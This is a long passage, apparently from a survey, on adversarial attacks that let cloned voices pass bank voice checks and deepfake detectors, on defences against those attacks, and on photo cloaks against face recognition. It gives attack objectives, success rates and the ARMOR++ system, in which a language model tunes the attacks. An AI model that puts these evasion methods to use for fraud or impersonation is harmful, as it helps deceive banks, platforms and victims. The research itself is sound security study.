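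Attackers deal with this by simulating many rooms or telephone lines and looking for a change to the sound that works on average across them, much as the designers of printed spectacles did with camera angles. This change usually has to be louder. A thief who phones a bank can avoid the room by feeding sound from a computer directly into an internet call.

Quiet changes to the attacker's own voice may fool a verifier, but a bank employee who listens to the call will hear a stranger. Kassis and Hengartner therefore began with a clone and altered that:

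minimise over δ: loss_detector(x + δ) + c · loss_verifier(x + δ, victim)

The first term is small when the detector classifies the sound as genuine, and the second is small when the verifier matches it to the victim. The constant c sets their relative weight. Without the second term, δ could fool the detector by damaging the features that make the clone match the victim. They also calculated δ directly on the sound wave. Earlier attacks had altered the spectrogram, and those changes often didn't survive conversion to sound and back.

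Kassis and Hengartner designed the attack to get past a speaker verifier, a fake-speech detector, a program that checks the words and a human listener. They calculated the changes to each recording on their own substitute models, then tested the results on detectors from the leading entries in the 2019 contest. The best success rate was 93.57%. Each recording took under five seconds to prepare, and the attack also worked over a telephone network.

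Their 2023 paper, *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, used no substitute models. It argued that detectors rely on a few superficial differences between real and synthetic recordings, which an attacker can remove or imitate without knowing anything about the detector being attacked. The attack's success rate reached 99% within six attempts against the weaker systems. Against Amazon's call-centre voice check, it was 10% for a single four-second attempt and over 40% within 30 seconds. Attempt limits would therefore help only if they were very strict. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) describes another attack on verifiers and detectors that needs no access to their workings.

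Seven of the 16 test attacks in ASVspoof 5 used a simpler kind of change, a filter that alters every recording from a given cloning program in the same way. The attacker calculates the filter once instead of starting again for each sentence. One type of filter targeted detectors and another targeted verifiers. The filters made detection harder for most entries limited to contest data, but had much less effect on entries that could use outside data.

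### Twelve detectors under eight attacks

In 2022, *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* reported that training on attacked recordings made detectors more robust. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) tested the idea more widely in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, running 12 detectors on five collections of recordings under eight attacks. Four attacks used ordinary processing: shifting the pitch, filtering, adding noise and storing the sound less precisely. The other four used the detector's gradients to calculate changes to the recording. One of these was projected gradient descent, an iterative method also used against face matchers.

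Six detectors that worked on the sound wave had an average AUC of 0.75 without an attack. Projected gradient descent cut this to 0.09, so they almost always rated a fake as more genuine than a real recording. Plain noise cut the average to 0.52, about the level of guessing. The average for the six detectors that used spectrograms fell from 0.86 to between 0.35 and 0.50, depending on the attack.

Uddin and colleagues then retrained four of the best detectors, two of each type, on attacked recordings. The middle row averages their published results for the same four over all eight attacks:

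| AUC | Sound-wave detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Under attack, before retraining | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Under attack, after retraining | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Retraining recovered about three quarters of the loss for the sound-wave detectors and nearly nine tenths for the others. That is better than adversarial training did in the 2025 face recognition contest, but the evidence has weaknesses. Uddin and colleagues don't say whether they recalculated the attacks against the retrained detectors, as an adaptive attacker would. Some pitch shifts were a full octave, which any listener would notice. The detectors averaged only about 0.6 on the ASVspoof 5 recordings before any attack.

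The spectrogram figures also contain errors. For one detector attacked with projected gradient descent, the paper gives an AUC of 0.57 and an EER of 22%. An EER of 22% implies an AUC of at least 0.78², or about 0.61, so the two can't both be right.

### Bank accounts and stolen money

In 2023 journalists showed that cloned voices could pass the voice checks used by banks and a welfare service. In February Joseph Cox of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, got into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain with a cloned voice and his date of birth, after the system had rejected several versions of the clone. In March Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia used a clone made from four minutes of audio and a customer number to reach his own account with Centrelink, the Australian welfare service. In April Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal got past the voice check on Chase's credit card line.

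These were single trials by people who had good recordings of themselves and the right personal details, so we can't use them to estimate how often such an attack would work. But the attack did work on systems that were protecting real accounts at the time.

The best-known thefts have deceived people instead of software. In early 2025, fraudsters phoned wealthy Italians in what seemed to be a cloned voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of Inter Milan football club, sent almost a million euros, which Italian police later traced to a Dutch account and froze. A better voice verifier at Moratti's bank wouldn't have helped, because he made the transfer himself.

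### Defending a phone call

**Challenge phrases** are randomly chosen words that the caller must repeat. They stop a thief who has only old recordings of the victim, but a cloning program can produce any sentence, and Kassis and Hengartner designed their attack for this kind of check. A code word agreed in advance within a family or company is more useful, because the thief doesn't know it, however good the cloned voice is.

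**Detecting clones during the call** requires no effort from the customer, but it would raise many false alarms. If one call in 10,000 used a clone, a detector with the RADAR winner's 5.1% error rate would catch about 95 of the 100 clones in a million calls and wrongly flag about 51,000 genuine calls. A bank could use such an alarm to ask another question, but not to block the caller. Audio watermarks would give fewer false alarms, but would only detect clones from generators that add them.

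**Calling back** on a number already on file defeats a cloned voice, since imitating a voice doesn't give the thief control of the victim's phone. It also protects people like Moratti, if they hang up and ring the supposed caller's office themselves. It fails if the thief has hijacked the number. NIST classes verification over the public telephone network as "restricted", which means an agency that uses it must assess the risk and offer an alternative.

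NIST's guidelines of July 2025, which replaced a 2020 version, state that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used" for authentication. They permit face matching only with a liveness check, and recommend that fewer than 7% of impostors' attacks succeed. The guidelines give no separate reason for treating voice more strictly than faces. One of their general reasons for limiting biometrics is that they aren't secrets, which applies strongly to a voice that anyone can copy from a few seconds of video. The guidelines are for US government agencies, so a private bank may keep its voice check. By mid-2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, had published criteria for the new version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

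Banks that keep voice checks argue that voice is one of several checks. Lloyds told Motherboard that its voice check was optional, was one of several layers of security, and was safer than the personal questions it replaced. Chase said customers had to give further information before making transactions. The comparison with personal questions is fair, since thieves can buy breached data that contains many of the answers. But in Cox's case, the other check at log-in was a date of birth.

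How much a voice match should count depends on whether thieves use cloned voices. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of genuine callers and 1% of thieves who use their own voices. A match is then 95 times as likely from the customer as from a thief. If thieves use clones and the verifier accepts half of them, a match is only 1.9 times as likely from the customer, which is almost no evidence. A mismatch is still ten times as likely from a thief (50%) as from the customer (5%). A bank can therefore reasonably add checks after a mismatch, but it shouldn't skip any because the voice matched.

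## Deliberate evasion of deepfake detectors, from 2020

Most tests of image and video detectors use fakes that were not designed to evade detection. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) tested detectors against a forger who is trying to evade them. Their main target was a network trained on 720,000 pictures, half real and half from a single GAN. It had also recognised fakes from ten other generators, and ordinary blurring and compression hardly affected it.

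| Attack | Access to the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 40% of pixels by one brightness step | Full | 0.966 | 0.27 |
| Change every pixel by one brightness step | Full | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| Paste a fixed patch over 1% of the picture | Full | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| Search the generator's inputs | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Change pixels by one step, using a substitute detector | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

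All five attacks left the detector doing worse than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5.

The pixel attacks began with the smallest change that would work:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is the detector's score for "fake", and c sets the weight of that score relative to the size of the change δ. The resulting changes were so small that saving the picture erased them, because image files round brightness to whole steps. Carlini and Farid therefore allowed changes of exactly one step out of 255 and looked for the fewest pixels to alter. Changing 1% of the pixels got half the fakes past the detector, and changing 4% got about 90% past.

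The patch is a square of noise, 24 pixels wide, in the corner of the picture. The same patch works on almost any fake, so the forger computes it only once, but a viewer can see the patch.

Searching the generator's inputs adds no noise to the image. Carlini and Farid used StyleGAN, a face generator that takes one list of numbers for broad features such as pose and hair, and another for details such as freckles. They found a single setting of the detail list that made the detector accept most generated faces as real, whatever their broad features.

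For the last attack, they trained their own detector, which was noticeably worse than the target (an AUC of 0.85). Image changes computed using this detector still misled the target. But both networks were trained on images from the same GAN, an advantage that a real forger may not have.

Fooling the targeted detector took changes about ten times smaller than those that fool an ordinary object classifier of the same design, plausibly because a detector relies on faint traces, which faint changes can hide or imitate. The average change followed the 8-by-8 grid that JPEG compression uses, so Carlini and Farid suspected that the detector had partly learned to recognise compression in its training data.

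### Keeping a change alive in a video

*Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) examined the same weakness in deepfake detectors. Video forgers have to deal with compression, which is usually much heavier than for still pictures. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), an overview of the field, describes compression as a natural defence because it removes adversarial noise along with traces of forgery.

An attacker can include the compression in the calculation:

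minimise over δ₁, …, δ_K: E[ Σ f(g(x_k + δ_k)) ] + λ Σ ‖δ_k₊₁ − δ_k‖²

Here x_k is frame k, δ_k is the change to it, and g is a random mix of compression, resizing and cropping. As with the printed spectacles, averaging over many versions of g favours changes that still work under all of them. Compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation.

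The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the changes similar from one frame to the next. Video formats store most frames as differences from their neighbours, so flickering noise takes up a lot of data and the compressor discards much of it. Flicker is also visible, and a detector that compares frames could pick it up.

The attack also has to work on enough frames. Suppose a detector checks 30 frames and flags the video if any one looks fake. If each altered frame passes with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the whole video passes only 0.95³⁰ = 21% of the time. Frames in a video resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher. A detector that averages its scores over the frames is easier to beat, because the attack can fail on a few frames and still succeed.

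Results on still pictures suggest that compression only partly restores a detector's performance. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024), the detector UnivFD had an AUC of 0.99 on a GPT-4o test set. Changes to the pictures, computed on a similar detector, cut this to 0.16. Shrinking the altered pictures and compressing them at JPEG quality 50 raised it to 0.75, and harsher processing gave 0.66. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from the processing itself. Before any such processing, changes computed on two less similar detectors lowered the AUC only to about 0.83.

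### Attacks that redraw the picture

Carlini and Farid thought it unrealistic to expect forgers to limit themselves to invisible changes. Someone who needs a portrait for a false account can use any convincing portrait. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, a forger who uploads different ones until one passes needs ten attempts on average.

**A second generator** can redraw a finished fake. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, describe a method that first adds random noise z to the picture x₀:

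x_t = √ᾱ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · z

A diffusion model then removes the noise. The closer ᾱ is to 0, the more of the original detail is lost and the more the model has to invent. For pictures with and without a hidden watermark, they proved that after this treatment

missed share + false alarm share ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ))) )

where W measures how far apart the two kinds of picture were beforehand, and erf is the error function from statistics. If the scaled distance √ᾱ · W equals the noise strength √(1 − ᾱ), the two error rates add up to at least 62%. If it is four times as large, the minimum is under 5%.

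Saberi and colleagues extended the watermark theory to deepfake detectors and concluded that a detector cannot be both accurate and robust, especially as fakes come to resemble real pictures. But the watermark bound assumes that watermarked and unwatermarked pictures both pass through the diffusion model. A forger would pass only the fakes through it, so a detector might learn to recognise the traces it leaves.

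**Matching frequency statistics** removes the regular patterns that generators leave. In the simplest version, the forger multiplies the strength of each frequency ω in the fake by

√( P_real(ω) / P_fake(ω) )

where P is the average power at that frequency in a collection of real or fake pictures. Frequencies that are too strong in fakes become weaker, and the averages match. *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (2023) instead uses natural-looking degradations of the picture, chosen to bring the statistics of fakes closer to those of real images.

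Attackers can **retrain the generator** so that every picture it makes is already designed to evade detection. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2024. Their method adjusts the generator until a substitute detector classifies its pictures as real, while a text prompt such as "a smiling face" controls their content. One of the eight detectors they tested lost 88% of its recall, the share of fakes it catches.

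### Adversarial training on familiar and unfamiliar data

Carlini and Farid expected adversarial training to offer only limited protection. In January 2026 a team at the French technology company Thales tested it on five detectors. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained the detectors on *FaceForensics++* and attacked them there and on Celeb-DF, a collection with a different face-swapping method. They used three attacks, including projected gradient descent and one that targets frequencies as well as pixels. These are the average shares of attacked pictures that the detectors misjudged:

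| Training | Familiar data, attack computed on the same design | Familiar data, other design | New data, same design | New data, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| One-step gradient attack | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Frequency attack | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
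| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, computed on all five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal on familiar data and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. On the new collection, most versions made the detectors more vulnerable. Serrano and colleagues report that training on projected gradient descent reduced successful attacks there by about 10%, but they compare an average over three attacks with the earlier result for only one of them. The average success rate for all three rose from 53% to 58%. Only training on the frequency attack slightly improved both measures on new data.

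The figures for new data also include some mistakes the detectors would have made without an attack. The untreated detectors had an AUC of only 0.80 on unattacked pictures from Celeb-DF.

Serrano and colleagues computed every attack on the original detectors and never recomputed it against the retrained ones, so they did not test an adaptive attacker. The 1.1% therefore shows that the retrained detectors can handle attacks like those in their training, but it is little evidence of how they would perform against a forger who has a copy of them. When the researchers left the frequency attack out of training, it succeeded 36% of the time even on familiar data.

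### A detector built on higher-order statistics

In a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Shahjahan and colleagues tried to make detectors more robust without adversarial training. They first tested seven recent detectors against Abdullah and colleagues' attack. The best, D³, was right 82% of the time, and most of the others were little better than guessing.

Their main idea is to measure properties of the frequencies that attackers haven't thought to correct. Matching average power fixes the variance, σ². Kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic, measures how often extreme values occur:

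kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where μ is the mean. For a bell curve it is 3. Suppose 1% of the values in a bell curve with variance 1 are replaced by spikes of size 5, such as a generator's grid pattern might cause. The variance rises by only 24%, but the kurtosis doubles to about 6. Turning all the values down restores the variance and leaves the kurtosis at 6, because the scale cancels out.

Adding the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis to an older frequency-based detector reduced its worst loss of recall from 88% to 10%. Shahjahan and colleagues also added these four statistics to D³, along with a branch that examines image noise, and its accuracy under one attack rose from 81.9% to 97.15%.

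The evidence from D³ is weaker than that improvement suggests. The original D³ ran with its published weights, while the new version was trained on ordinary pictures from the same collection as the attacked ones. Shahjahan and colleagues also didn't test the noise branch separately. As they describe the design, D³ computes kurtosis over three numbers at a time, one from each branch. The kurtosis of any three numbers that aren't all equal is exactly 1.5, so it can't distinguish one image from another. The simpler frequency detector is better evidence for the idea.

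The main tests used existing attacks, which were not adapted to the defence. In a preliminary test of an adaptive attack, Shahjahan and colleagues made the kurtosis of fakes match that of real pictures. This reduced the improved frequency detector's recall by about 30%, compared with 10% to 28% for the existing attacks. The defence still helped, but the attacker only had to add kurtosis to the attack's calculation.

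The new D³ also gained little on a collection of fakes with added noise. Shahjahan and colleagues consider such attacks less threatening because the noise lowers image quality. That may be true of the collection they used, but Carlini and Farid's one-step changes were invisible.

### Language models that run the attack

Combining several attacks used to require an expert to choose the settings. In July 2026 Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, described a system that automates much of this work. A model that accepts pictures examines the fake and marks areas to concentrate on. A language model then adjusts the settings of five attack methods after each round, based on how well they worked against three substitute detectors. The methods include changes to frequencies, small geometric shifts and changes to a few important pixels. An ordinary search program mixes the results:

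x_mixed = x + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₅δ₅

where the weights w are at least zero and add up to 1. The system never queries the target.

Korgialas and colleagues tested it on AADD-2025, a benchmark from a contest in attacking deepfake detectors. The target was a transformer, a different type of network from the three substitutes:

| Attack and defence | Low-quality fakes accepted | High-quality fakes accepted |
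|---|---|---|
| Best conventional attack, no defence | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| ARMOR++, no defence | 44.3% | 32.1% |
| ARMOR++, random resizing | 27.6% | 19.8% |
| ARMOR++, adversarial training | 19.8% | 14.2% |

The defenders didn't prepare for ARMOR++, and the attack wasn't adapted to either defence. An attack that averaged over random sizes would probably do better against the resizing.

The language models account for only part of the gain. The system succeeded on 10.4% of low-quality fakes with fixed settings and equal weights, 28.7% with the search for weights but without the language model's adjustments, and 44.3% when complete. The complete system could also double the permitted size of the changes when it stopped making progress. Without that option, its success rate was 37.4%.

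The test favoured the attacker because the substitutes were trained on the same pictures as the target. The successful fakes had an average structural similarity to the originals of about 0.69, where 1 means identical, so many of them were probably visibly damaged.

### The limit on any detector

All these attacks exploit particular detectors, but *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved a mathematical limit on every possible detector of AI-generated text. The same proof holds for any two kinds of content.

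The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated content. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of pictures, between the probability that a generated picture belongs to the set and the probability that a real one does. It is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The pictures that a detector flags are one such set. The share of fakes it catches, r, can therefore exceed the share of real pictures it wrongly flags, f, by at most TV:

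r ≤ f + TV

Since r also can't exceed 1, the area under the curve of r against f is at most

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With TV = 0.5, it gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The pessimistic argument also assumes that the total variation distance (TV) shrinks as generators improve. The evidence for this in the 2023 paper comes from a toy language and from GPT-2, whose larger versions produced text closer to human writing. It doesn't show how close generated images are to real ones.

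The bound can also be turned round to estimate TV from a detector's results:

TV ≥ 1 − √( 2(1 − AUC) )

The winning detector in the 2026 NTIRE contest on synthetic images had an AUC of 0.972 on damaged images, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.76 between the real and generated images in that set. Some of that distance may come from differences in subject or processing, but the two groups were still far from indistinguishable.

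The limit also does not explain Carlini and Farid's results. If attacked fakes were identical to real photographs, every detector would have an AUC of 0.5. The detector they attacked had an AUC of 0.0005, so reversing its scores would have separated those fakes from real photographs almost perfectly. The altered fakes therefore still differed from real photographs.

### Many pictures and many frames

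Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one sample. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can examine many posts. With n independent samples from the same source, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast:

TV_n = 1 − exp(−nC + smaller terms)

where C is a positive constant, called the Chernoff information, that depends on how much the two kinds of content differ. Suppose a trace appears in 60% of fakes and 40% of real pictures, so that TV is 0.2. For 25 independent pictures, TV rises to 0.69 and the limit on the AUC rises from 0.68 to 0.95. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

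This works only if all the samples are fake or all are real. If a forger adds one fake to an account full of genuine photographs, the detector has only one fake sample to use.

A ten-second video has about 300 frames, but they share a face, a camera, a generator and a compression program. If the detector's scores for any two frames have a correlation of ρ, averaging n frames is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

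independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 300 frames are worth two, and with ρ = 0.1 they are worth about ten. Adding frames can never take the total above 1/ρ.

Chakraborty and colleagues also have a theorem for dependent samples. It divides them into independent groups and adds a requirement proportional to

(1/TV) · Σ (c_j − 1)ρ_j

where group j has c_j samples with dependence ρ_j. They had paragraphs on different topics in mind. A single continuous shot is closer to one large group, so each extra frame also raises the number of frames required. Several separate shots would help more than a longer one.

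However, averaging frame scores leaves out jitter and other evidence that appears only across frames. In theory, the best detector for a whole video is at least as good as the best one for a single frame, but the number of frames is a poor measure of how much better it is.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Carlini and Farid argued that detectors are useful even if a determined forger can beat them, because they make forgery harder. Their example was Andrew Walz, an invented candidate for the US Congress with a verified Twitter account. A 17-year-old student had created him using a portrait from a website that generates faces. A detector would have flagged the original portrait as 87% likely to be fake, and the student probably wouldn't have known how to alter it to evade detection.

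That seems right for casual forgers, but anyone with the right software now needs very little computing time. *ARMOR++* took about 75 seconds per picture on one consumer graphics card, plus roughly 25 seconds for the language models. At a success rate of 44.3%, that is under four minutes of computing for each low-quality fake that passes. Adversarial training raises this to about eight and a half minutes. These estimates leave out the time needed to train the substitute detectors, and they hold only if the forger can keep submitting new pictures. A platform could hinder forgers more by limiting uploads than by doubling the computing time they need.

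The evidence does not establish that detection must fail. That claim depends on how fast the total variation distance between real and generated pictures and video shrinks, which nobody has measured well, and on the detector having only one sample. Claims that detectors are robust are also poorly supported, since none of the three defence studies from 2026 included a full test against an adaptive attacker.

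Carlini and Farid point out that a forger who can respond to a detector has the advantage over hours or days, and most people see a social media post within the first few hours. But over months or years, investigators can learn which generators and attacks were in use and go back to old files, which the forger can't change once someone else has saved them.

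## Altering one's own photographs to escape recognition, from 2020

People also make adversarial changes to their own photographs to stop strangers' software from recognising them. By early 2020 Clearview AI had collected over 3 billion photographs from the internet without the consent of the people in them, and could identify millions of people by their faces. In response, *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced a free program that slightly alters a photograph before its owner posts it. People had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021.

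Researchers call such a change a cloak. It alters only the picture that a company stores under the user's name. The picture that someone later wants to identify, perhaps from a street camera or a stalker's phone, is unaltered. The cloak succeeds if the two no longer match.

### Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes tries to corrupt what a recogniser learns about a person. For each photograph x, it solves

minimise over δ: ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖, keeping the visible change below ρ

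Here Φ is a network that computes embeddings, and x_T is a photograph of someone else, whom the program picks because their embeddings are far from the user's. If a company trains a model on the cloaked pictures, the model links the user's name to the wrong region of the embedding space. The embedding of an ordinary picture of the user then lies closer to those of someone else in the database, so the model gives the picture that person's name. This requires enough other people in the database. In one test, protection rose from 68% with two people to over 99% with more than six.

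Cloaks made on one network often failed on another, so Shan and colleagues computed them on adversarially trained networks, which ignore many of the faint image patterns that other networks don't use. Protection then exceeded 95% on other networks. They also gave the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ 50 cloaked photographs of one of the researchers, then 32 ordinary ones to identify. All three services failed every time. With cloaks from a normally trained network, Amazon had failed only 34% of the time and Face++ had never failed.

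Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that large systems don't retrain on each person. They compute embeddings with a fixed network, store them and search for the nearest one. LowKey therefore tries to move the stored embedding away from the place where the real face will land:

maximise over x′: ½ · average over i of [ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)‖² + ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(G(x′))‖² ] − α · D(x, x′)

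The altered photograph is x′, and the fᵢ are four recognition networks, including the step that finds and crops the face. G blurs the picture, so the cloak has to work with and without blurring. D measures how different the two pictures look to a person, and α sets how much this difference counts.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested both programs on photographs of 530 celebrities, 100 of whom had all their stored pictures cloaked. In the Amazon test they added a million pictures of other people. These are the shares of ordinary pictures that the services recognised:

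| Service and test | Stored pictures unaltered | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the closest 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters because police officers can look through a list of 50 candidates. The Fawkes figures are far worse than the 100% protection that Shan and colleagues reported for one person. The larger test is more convincing, and a third group also found that the original version of Fawkes worked only on the network it was designed for.

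### A photograph can't change after it is posted

That third group made a more basic objection. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that even a much better cloak would eventually fail because of the order in which the two sides act. If y is an ordinary picture of the user, the user needs

s_t(x′, y) < τ_t for every recogniser t, now and in future

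where s_t is that recogniser's similarity score and τ_t its threshold. The company needs only one recogniser that breaks this condition, and can choose it years after saving the photograph. Faces change slowly enough that pictures of someone at 20 can identify them at 30. Suppose each new generation of recogniser had only a 20% chance of defeating a given cloak, independently of the others. The cloak would survive ten generations with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

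Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways for a company to exploit this. In each run, they cloaked every stored photograph of one of 530 celebrities, and they averaged the results over 20 people. An ordinary recogniser misidentified new pictures of these people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

A company can **retrain** its recogniser on cloaked photographs, which it can make itself because the cloaking programs are public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked photographs of 265 people and trained a network to treat the cloaked and original versions as the same person. The network's error rate was then no higher for other cloaked users than for anyone else. The training took only 500 steps of 32 pictures each. It is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the attack can't adapt to the new network.

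The company can also **wait** for newer recognition models. An updated Fawkes, released in April 2021, worked on several older networks but failed on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey still worked on MagFace, but it was much less effective against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general model for pictures and text, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. That recogniser was wrong about 8% of the time on ordinary pictures and 16% of the time for people who used LowKey. OpenAI had released CLIP in the same month as LowKey, and neither CLIP nor MagFace was designed to resist cloaks.

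Better cloaks don't rescue the older photographs. When half of a person's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the updated one, a recogniser that the updated cloak alone fooled every time was wrong only 6% of the time. A search uses the best match among all the stored pictures x₁, x₂, …:

score = max over j of s(xⱼ, y)

so every one of them has to fail. If each of 20 cloaked photographs had a 95% chance of not matching, independently of the others, there would be only a 36% chance that none matched. A single unaltered picture was enough to break much of the protection in the experiments, and most people already have some online. A company could even ignore everything posted after the first cloaking programs appeared.

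Shan and colleagues had anticipated that some of a user's photographs would be uncloaked. In their tests, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% were uncloaked. They suggested opening a second account with pictures of an invented person, altered so that their embeddings resemble those of the user's uncloaked photographs. The recogniser may then give the invented name to the user's face. This kept protection above 87% with up to 31% of the user's pictures uncloaked, if the user knew which network the company used. The method still depends on today's networks.

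A cloak must also leave the person recognisable to friends, so the information that identifies the face must still be in the photograph. A recogniser that used the same features as people do would find that information, however good the cloak's mathematics. Programs that replace the face with an invented one avoid this problem, because a later recogniser can't recover a face that is no longer in the picture, but they also stop friends from recognising the person.

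### What a temporary cloak is worth

Shan and colleagues acknowledged that Fawkes was not future-proof and presented it as a first step. The best argument for cloaks is that most searches are run in bulk, with current software, by companies that have no interest in any particular user. If few people use cloaks, these companies have little reason to retrain their recognisers to handle cloaked photographs.

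Current cloaks do better at this than early ones and take less effort. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, a program that needs one photograph. It generates eight artificial pictures of the same person in different poses and lighting, then computes a single pattern that works on all of them. The user can add this pattern to any later photograph with almost no computing.

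Yahn and colleagues tested the patterns on six recognition networks. In 85% to 88% of searches on one collection, the closest match to the cloaked picture was someone else. On a collection of celebrities the figure was 81%, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. These averages include some tests on the network used to compute the pattern, which is easier to fool than an unfamiliar one. Because the pattern is reused, anyone who obtains one photograph both with and without it can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern, then remove it from the other photographs.

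The argument from bulk searches is reasonable for someone who wants to make casual searches harder this year, but weak for anyone with a serious reason to hide. Companies upgrade their recognisers for many reasons unrelated to cloaks, and users usually can't check whether their cloaks still work. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that cloaks will persuade cautious people to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. They call instead for laws that restrict face recognition.

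### Paint that can change

Someone who alters their face in front of a live camera has the advantage of acting after the operator has chosen a recogniser, and can change the pattern if it stops working. The spectacles and hat stickers from earlier experiments offer this advantage, but they need careful printing, and many work only for one wearer.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for patterns that anyone could paint on. Their program adjusted only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons, to lower the similarity between pictures of the same person. They then painted 20 people with water-based paint and paint sticks, which took five to ten minutes per pattern, and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. Ten recognition networks tried to match the pictures:

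| Pattern | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy of any network | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paint | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Computed chevrons | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |
| Computed stripes, restricted colours | 82.8% | 62.1% | 96.8% |

The computed patterns were clearly better than random paint at preventing recognition, but most of the larger networks still recognised over 90% of the pictures. In the simulation, where an image generator drew the same chevrons onto photographs, average accuracy was only 26%.

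The recognisers were helped by even lighting, high image quality and the fact that all the pictures of each person came from one day. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also set the thresholds using these 20 people, who were easy to tell apart. A search of millions of people needs a stricter threshold, and painted faces, which score lower, might fall below it more often. Several participants reported that Face ID didn't unlock their phones while they wore the paint, which fits this explanation but wasn't a controlled test.

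Someone who walks past several cameras has to evade all of them. If a recogniser is 80% accurate, the chance that five independent pictures would all fail to match is 0.03%. Pictures of the same painted face are not independent, so the real chance is probably higher, especially with a weak recogniser. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say the aim is to make mass surveillance harder, for instance at a legal protest, and concede that covering the face would be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

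The advantage of moving second also lasts only while recognition is done live. If the operator keeps the video, the painted face in it can no longer be changed, and a newer recogniser can search for it later.

Researchers measure these protections so differently that it is hard to say which kind works best. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) reviewed 112 ways of hiding a face's identity and found 69 different measures of success, 60 of which appeared in fewer than a tenth of the studies. Worn and projected patterns reached success rates of up to 100%, but often in tests of one device or a few networks. Pixel changes worked poorly against recognisers they were not designed for, and compression, resizing and filtering weakened them.

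Wei and colleagues also describe cameras that never record an identifiable face, for example because they capture only 16 by 12 pixels. Such cameras avoid the problem of later recognisers, but the camera's owner has to choose to install one.

### Making faces hard to swap and voices hard to clone

A similar change can target the programs that make deepfakes. If E is the network that computes the victim's embedding for a face swap and S the network that draws the new face, the victim can alter a photograph x before posting it, in either of two ways:

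maximise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, so that the swap shows someone else

maximise over δ: ‖S(x + δ) − S(x)‖, so that the swap is visibly damaged

In both cases δ has to stay too small for viewers to mind. Voice protection works the same way. The speaker adds quiet sounds that move the recording's embedding towards that of another voice, so a cloning program that relies on this embedding imitates the wrong person.

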